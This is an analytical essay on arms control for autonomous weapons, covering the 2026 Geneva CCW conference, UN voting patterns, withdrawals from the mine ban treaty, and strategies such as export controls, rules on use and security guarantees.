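The answer is less certain for weapons that search for vehicles or people on land. There is no public evidence that the United States has fielded one, while Russia apparently has and Ukraine has reportedly tested one. The United States could be behind because it is strong and feels safe, because it hasn't recently fought a long ground war against heavy jamming, or because its officials don't yet trust the software. It could also have such a weapon and be keeping it secret.

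## What this means for arms control aimed at major powers

Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them, including the strongest military powers, can block an agreement. In November 2026 the members held a review conference in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a binding agreement.

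### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The conference started slowly because Russia disputed the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move toward a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. By midweek, the coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site JURIST. Because some of these states were only open to negotiating, not all 98 would necessarily have signed.

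Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way over the last two days. They first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied a binding text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft mentioned neither. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

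States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide later whether it should be binding. Russia or the United States can therefore block the text, or accept it and still prevent states from making it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. It is a step forward in that states now have a mandate to draft an instrument, though they are not obliged to finish it.

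JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and that Russia argued the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian report.

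Voluntary norms have not done much better. In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of meetings outside the United Nations that produces non-binding declarations. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the previous one in 2024. By refusing to sign in Spain, the United States made its preference for voluntary norms in Geneva less convincing.

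### How threatened states vote

In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Most of its members are militarily weak, which suggests that weakness does not make states reluctant to accept limits. The table shows how some weak, threatened and strong states voted then and a year earlier. It draws on the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), on the official record of the 2024 vote in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and on Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

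| State | Position | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, Malta, Kiribati | Weak, fairly secure | Yes | Co-sponsored |
| Ukraine | Weaker side in a war | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Weak, threatened | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Poland | Weaker than Russia, threatened | Abstained | Abstained |
| Armenia | Weak, threatened | Yes or absent | Co-sponsored |
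| Moldova, Philippines | Weak, threatened | Yes | Co-sponsored |
| Pakistan | Weaker than India, threatened | Yes | Yes or absent |
| United States | Strong | Yes | No |
| Russia | Strong | No | No |
| China | Strong | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Strong in its region | Abstained | No |
| Turkey | Strong in its region | Abstained | Abstained |

"Yes or absent" means a state neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Sixteen of the 193 members cast no vote in 2025, so some states with this label may have been absent. "Co-sponsored" refers to the committee version. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists its sponsors. Overall support has changed little since then, with 163 states backing the latest resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

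Military weakness by itself doesn't predict reluctance to support arms control. Only 13 states voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained, and they included the United States, Russia and China.

Immediate threat seemed a better predictor in 2024, when Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained. But by 2025 only Poland was still abstaining, although Russia was no less of a threat to the others. Romania aside, these countries had no reason to feel much safer in 2023 either, yet Computer Weekly doesn't list the other five among the opponents or abstainers in that year's committee vote. A threat that lasted all three years can't easily explain why most of them abstained only in 2024.

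Changes in the text are a more likely explanation. The 2024 resolution set up consultations open to all UN members, while the 2025 version only encouraged "further exchanges" and directed states back to the CCW. Governments that wanted to keep the issue in the CCW, where decisions need consensus, had a reason to abstain on the first and accept the second. This is an inference from the texts, since voting records don't include governments' reasons.

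Armenia is harder to reconcile with the desperation hypothesis. It lost a war to a richer neighbour with better drones, yet it co-sponsored the resolution, possibly because a country with few autonomous weapons loses little by limiting them and gains if its enemy accepts the same limits. Moldova and the Philippines are in a similar position. A country's ability to make or sell advanced drones seems to predict its reluctance to accept limits better than the danger it faces, although Ukraine makes millions of drones and did not oppose the 2025 resolution.

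Threatened states do support some discussion of military AI. Ukraine, Poland, the Baltic states, Pakistan and Turkey all co-sponsored a broader and softer resolution on military AI in 2025, according to the United Nations committee record. The United States voted against it after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. The United States had not become weaker between the two votes, so its change of government explains the reversal better than a change in its security.

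These votes are weak evidence of what governments would do under pressure, because the resolutions create no obligations and a state that votes for one can still buy autonomous weapons.

### Leaving the mine ban

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a tougher test because it binds its members, which may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

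In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they said Russia had become more dangerous. In July of that year Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so other members disputed whether Ukraine could do this.

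In this case, threat predicts behaviour much better than weakness. Most weak countries stayed in the treaty, including Moldova and the Philippines, while the countries that left were relatively rich and bordered Russia. Five of the six were at peace, so combat experience can't explain their decisions. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay, so governments facing a similar threat can still disagree about what it requires. In December 2025, 159 states voted for a resolution supporting the treaty and only Russia voted against.

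The withdrawals from the mine ban support the desperation hypothesis's claim about limits. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stopped abstaining in votes on autonomous weapons in the same year that they left the ban. Apparently they were willing to support a resolution that did not restrict them while leaving a treaty that restricted their defences.

Mines are an imperfect comparison for autonomous weapons. Armies have used mines for more than a century and know how well they slow an attack, so a government can be fairly sure what it gains by leaving the mine ban. It would know much less about the value of an autonomous drone whose software might fail when the enemy changes its camouflage.

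The mine ban covers every anti-personnel mine, so a member that wants even one minefield has to leave the treaty. Most proposals for autonomous weapons would prohibit some and regulate others, so a threatened state might stay in a treaty that let it use autonomous weapons against tanks but not people.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that a state could stop requiring human approval by changing a software setting, without announcing it or leaving any treaty. Compliance could therefore collapse without any formal withdrawals.

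### Five ways to limit autonomous weapons

Governments could start with an agreement among the major powers or a treaty that leaves them out. They could also control exports, regulate how armies use autonomous weapons, or reduce threatened states' need for these weapons.

| Strategy | Who must comply | What outsiders can check | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among major powers | The United States, Russia and China | Large weapons, public policy, some exercises | Refusal by any of the three |
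| Treaty without them | States that join | Laws, purchases, exports | Producers and threatened states staying out |
| Controls on components and exports | Manufacturers, sellers and their governments | Sales of finished weapons, parts in wreckage | Smuggling, civilian parts, free software |
| Rules on use and human approval | Commanders and weapon designers | Designs, training, captured drones | Lost radio links, secret changes of settings |
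| Security guarantees and supplier responsibility | Allies and arms suppliers | Alliance commitments, deliveries, support contracts | An unreliable ally or a less careful seller |

The earlier example of a threatened state, which adopted the weapon after 1.75 years, roughly illustrates how these strategies might work. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that breaking a treaty would cost the state $20 billion in lost aid and trade, that export controls would halve the speed at which its weapon improves, that rules on use would make the state count errors in full, and that an ally's guarantee would halve what it could lose. In the last column, fighting makes the weapon improve ten times faster.

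| Change | Delay in peacetime | Delay in war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 years | 2 months |
| Treaty penalty | 3.75 years | 4.5 months |
| Export controls | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| Rules on use | 4 years | 5 months |
| Security guarantee | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| All four | 24 years | 29 months |

Each measure alone roughly doubles the delay, but together they increase it almost fourteenfold, because the guarantee and the export controls multiply the effect of the others. War shortens all of these delays, and if combat exposure matters as much as the example assumes, measures that would hold for years in peacetime could fail within months of an invasion. The table omits an agreement among the major powers because it would not directly change a smaller state's costs or benefits.

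### An agreement among the major powers

The capacity hypothesis is the best reason to seek this kind of agreement. If money and skill determine who adopts first, restraining the three powers would restrain the likely leaders. The agreement would lose value as cheap computers and free software let other countries catch up.

If desperation is the main reason countries adopt autonomous weapons, an agreement limited to major powers would cover the wrong countries. It would leave out Ukraine, Taiwan and Iran, which have more reason to fear defeat. It could still slow an arms race between the United States and China, since each might feel desperate in a war with the other.

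Under the combat-exposure hypothesis, when an agreement is negotiated matters more than which states join it. Russia would have to give up weapons it is improving in a war, and it is unlikely to do so before that war ends. The United States and China aren't fighting each other, so they could agree more easily now than after a war had begun.

Outsiders could most easily verify limits on large systems. In the naval treaty of 1922, the leading sea powers limited their battleships, which were hard to hide and easy to count. A comparable agreement today might limit large uncrewed warships or keep armed autonomous submarines out of certain waters. It could do little about the software in small drones, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for an operator's approval before attacking.

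Even a narrow agreement would face resistance. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, which linked the demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, but their votes are not encouraging for talks about conventional weapons.

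### A treaty without the major powers

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to draft a ban elsewhere, and they finished it in about a year. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in a similar way in 2008.

A coalition is already forming. The number of states that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the original 42 said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW, and some may not be willing to leave it. Hiebert argues that middle powers should at least write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its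 value.

The desperation hypothesis implies that such a treaty would attract the states that least need restraining. New Zealand could join without much risk, while Poland would probably stay out. A member could also leave when its neighbour became threatening, as five members of the mine ban treaty did. Armenia's vote suggests that some threatened states would join, but perhaps only if their enemies did too, and Azerbaijan would have little reason to join.

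The capacity hypothesis points to a different gap. China, Turkey and the United States are among the main sellers of armed drones, and none of the three voted for the 2025 resolution. If the main sellers stay out of the treaty, it can still stop its members from buying these weapons, but non-members will have plenty of suppliers.

If combat exposure drives adoption, a treaty among peaceful countries will look successful until one of them has to fight. Members could prepare by agreeing in advance which autonomous weapons they may keep in wartime. A treaty that allows autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and vehicles would be easier to comply with during a war than a total ban, though it would leave more of the technology in use.

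Treaty members could check one another's laws, purchases and exports, but not every software setting. Supporters often hope that a treaty will also influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but it almost entirely stopped using them after 1991. The norm restrained it for decades in wars that didn't threaten its survival. But in November 2024 it agreed to give such mines to Ukraine, a weaker partner that was short of soldiers and was then still a full member of the ban.

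### Controls on components and exports

Export controls work best if capacity is the main obstacle to adoption. American restrictions on armed drones seem to have delayed some buyers, but they stopped working once China was willing to sell.

Finished weapons are the easiest to control. A government can require a licence for a loitering munition, and investigators can often identify its manufacturer from wreckage. Controls could slow the spread of off-the-shelf and specially built weapons, which depend on a few manufacturers, but would have much less effect on homemade quadcopters that run free software.

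Parts are harder to control, as the American modules smuggled into Russia show. A seller can't tell whether a customer wants a small computer for a drone, a school project or a machine that sorts parcels. Controls strict enough to block every small computer would severely damage ordinary trade.

A threatened state will also pay more to get around the controls, as the desperation hypothesis predicts. In the example above, if the weapon's effect on the chance of defeat stays at five percentage points, its price would have to rise from $10 billion to more than $42.5 billion before the threatened state gave it up. The secure state didn't want it even at $10 billion. Higher prices could therefore deter secure states first and leave the weapons with the states most determined to use them.

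War makes evading supply restrictions more worthwhile and gives both sides practice at finding substitutes. But armies at war also use up weapons quickly and need steady supplies. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both depend on Chinese supplies, so China could probably disrupt production on either side for a while. A restriction on fibre-optic cable could backfire, though, because an army that ran short of it would have more reason to let software choose targets.

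Export controls also have to favour one side in a war or treat both alike. Ukraine's supporters don't want to cut off its electronics to slow Russia. Equal controls could give an advantage to the side with larger stocks and better smugglers, which will often be the stronger side.

### Rules on use and human approval

The 2028 instrument is most likely to contain rules on use, since Russia and the United States both say that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Such rules could restrict where a weapon operates, how long it searches and what it attacks, and could require human approval for each target.

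Human approval is hardest to require where jamming covers a whole area, because the army must then control the drone by cable, give up the attack or break the rule. A limit on the kind of target avoids this problem because engineers can build it into the drone before launch, for instance by training it to recognise armoured vehicles and ignore people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve human control over the use of force, and Stop Killer Robots complains that the Geneva decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be easier to verify than a requirement for approval. Investigators who recovered a working drone could run pictures of soldiers through its software and see whether it selected them as targets. They would still have to prove that the army had issued that version of the software and that nobody had changed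 it after capture.

If desperation drives adoption, commanders who are losing will be the first to break these rules. So far Ukraine has officially kept its rule requiring human approval, while Russia, the stronger side, has apparently accepted fewer limits. But Ukraine's rule is easier to keep while cable and terminal guidance still work, and Ukraine might abandon it if Russia found a way to defeat both.

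If the capacity hypothesis is right, another concern is that poor armies may be unable to comply. To follow a rule that a weapon must distinguish a soldier from a farmer, an army needs good software and realistic tests. Rich countries could share test data or offer to test other countries' weapons, though many armies would hesitate to show an outsider how their weapons work.

Combat can help armies comply with arms control rules by providing footage that makes recognition more accurate, but it also encourages them to shorten their tests. Rules may last longest when each side can see whether the other is following them. If neither side's drones attack ambulances, for example, each has some reason to keep sparing them, because the other can retaliate. This is less likely to work when errors are common, since one side may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

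### Security guarantees and responsible suppliers

If the desperation hypothesis is right, a security guarantee addresses the cause of adoption, because a country that trusts an ally to defend it has less to gain from an unreliable weapon. The guarantee would also help if combat exposure is the main cause, because it might prevent a war.

The mine ban suggests this strategy may fail. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all had NATO's promise of collective defence when they decided to leave the ban. Apparently they wanted to be able to slow an invasion before help arrived, or weren't certain that enough help would come. Other threatened states have stronger reasons to doubt promises of protection. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. Armenia may have relied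 too much on its alliance with Russia before the war of 2020.

Alliances also increase a country's capacity to adopt autonomous weapons. Taiwan bought its Altius munitions from an American company, and NATO countries buy weapons from one another. A security guarantee could therefore both reduce a country's fear and speed up its adoption of these weapons. To limit them, an ally would have to attach conditions to its help, such as keeping human approval switched on in drones. The ally would find it hard to insist on this while fielding less restricted weapons itself.

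Suppliers without formal alliances can take responsibility too. They could train the buyer's operators, keep records of each weapon's settings, investigate suspected misuse and refuse to sell weapons that target people. The same conditions could apply to governments that arm militias. A supplier also keeps some influence after delivery because it could withhold software updates if it found a breach.

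This influence is strongest over countries that can't write their own software, so it would do little to restrain Ukraine or Russia. It lasts only while other suppliers apply similar conditions.

Outsiders can check a public guarantee and many arms deliveries, but not whether an ally will fight. They would also struggle to learn whether a supplier had enforced its conditions, since both the supplier and the buyer might prefer to keep a violation secret.

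### Why it may still be right to start with the major powers

The best argument for concentrating on the major powers is that they supply many weak states with weapons and also give them reasons to want those weapons. Ukraine and the Baltic states fear Russia, Taiwan fears China, and Iran has fought the United States. It is difficult to ask Latvia to give up a weapon that Russia is free to use. A limit that Russia accepted and kept would influence Latvia more than another UN resolution with 160 votes.

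Major powers also supply much of the technology, and very few countries can make the chips that most guidance software runs on. Even if smuggling defeats a complete embargo, the main producers could raise costs and slow large-scale production by restricting exports. A coalition of states without chip factories or large drone exporters could not have a comparable effect.

The behaviour of major powers also sets precedents. Writers cite the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon more than any other, although the United States opposes a treaty. Hariri and Wingender found that countries adopt weapons sooner when a neighbour has done so. This doesn't prove that neighbours copy each other, but it suggests that restraint by a large military could slow adoption in nearby countries. If Russia showed that autonomous drones win battles, other armies would have a reason to buy them whatever the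 United Nations decided.

Other states can act before the major powers agree to a general treaty, and the major powers themselves could begin by restricting what they sell. The United States, Russia and China all have enemies among armed groups, and none would benefit if those groups could buy weapons that find and attack people without a pilot. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly already warned of proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". An agreement on such sales would also need Turkey and Israel, which matter more as drone suppliers than their size would suggest. Because it would not limit the major powers' own arsenals, it would be less ambitious than the treaty most states wanted in Geneva, but Moscow and Washington would have fewer reasons to refuse it.
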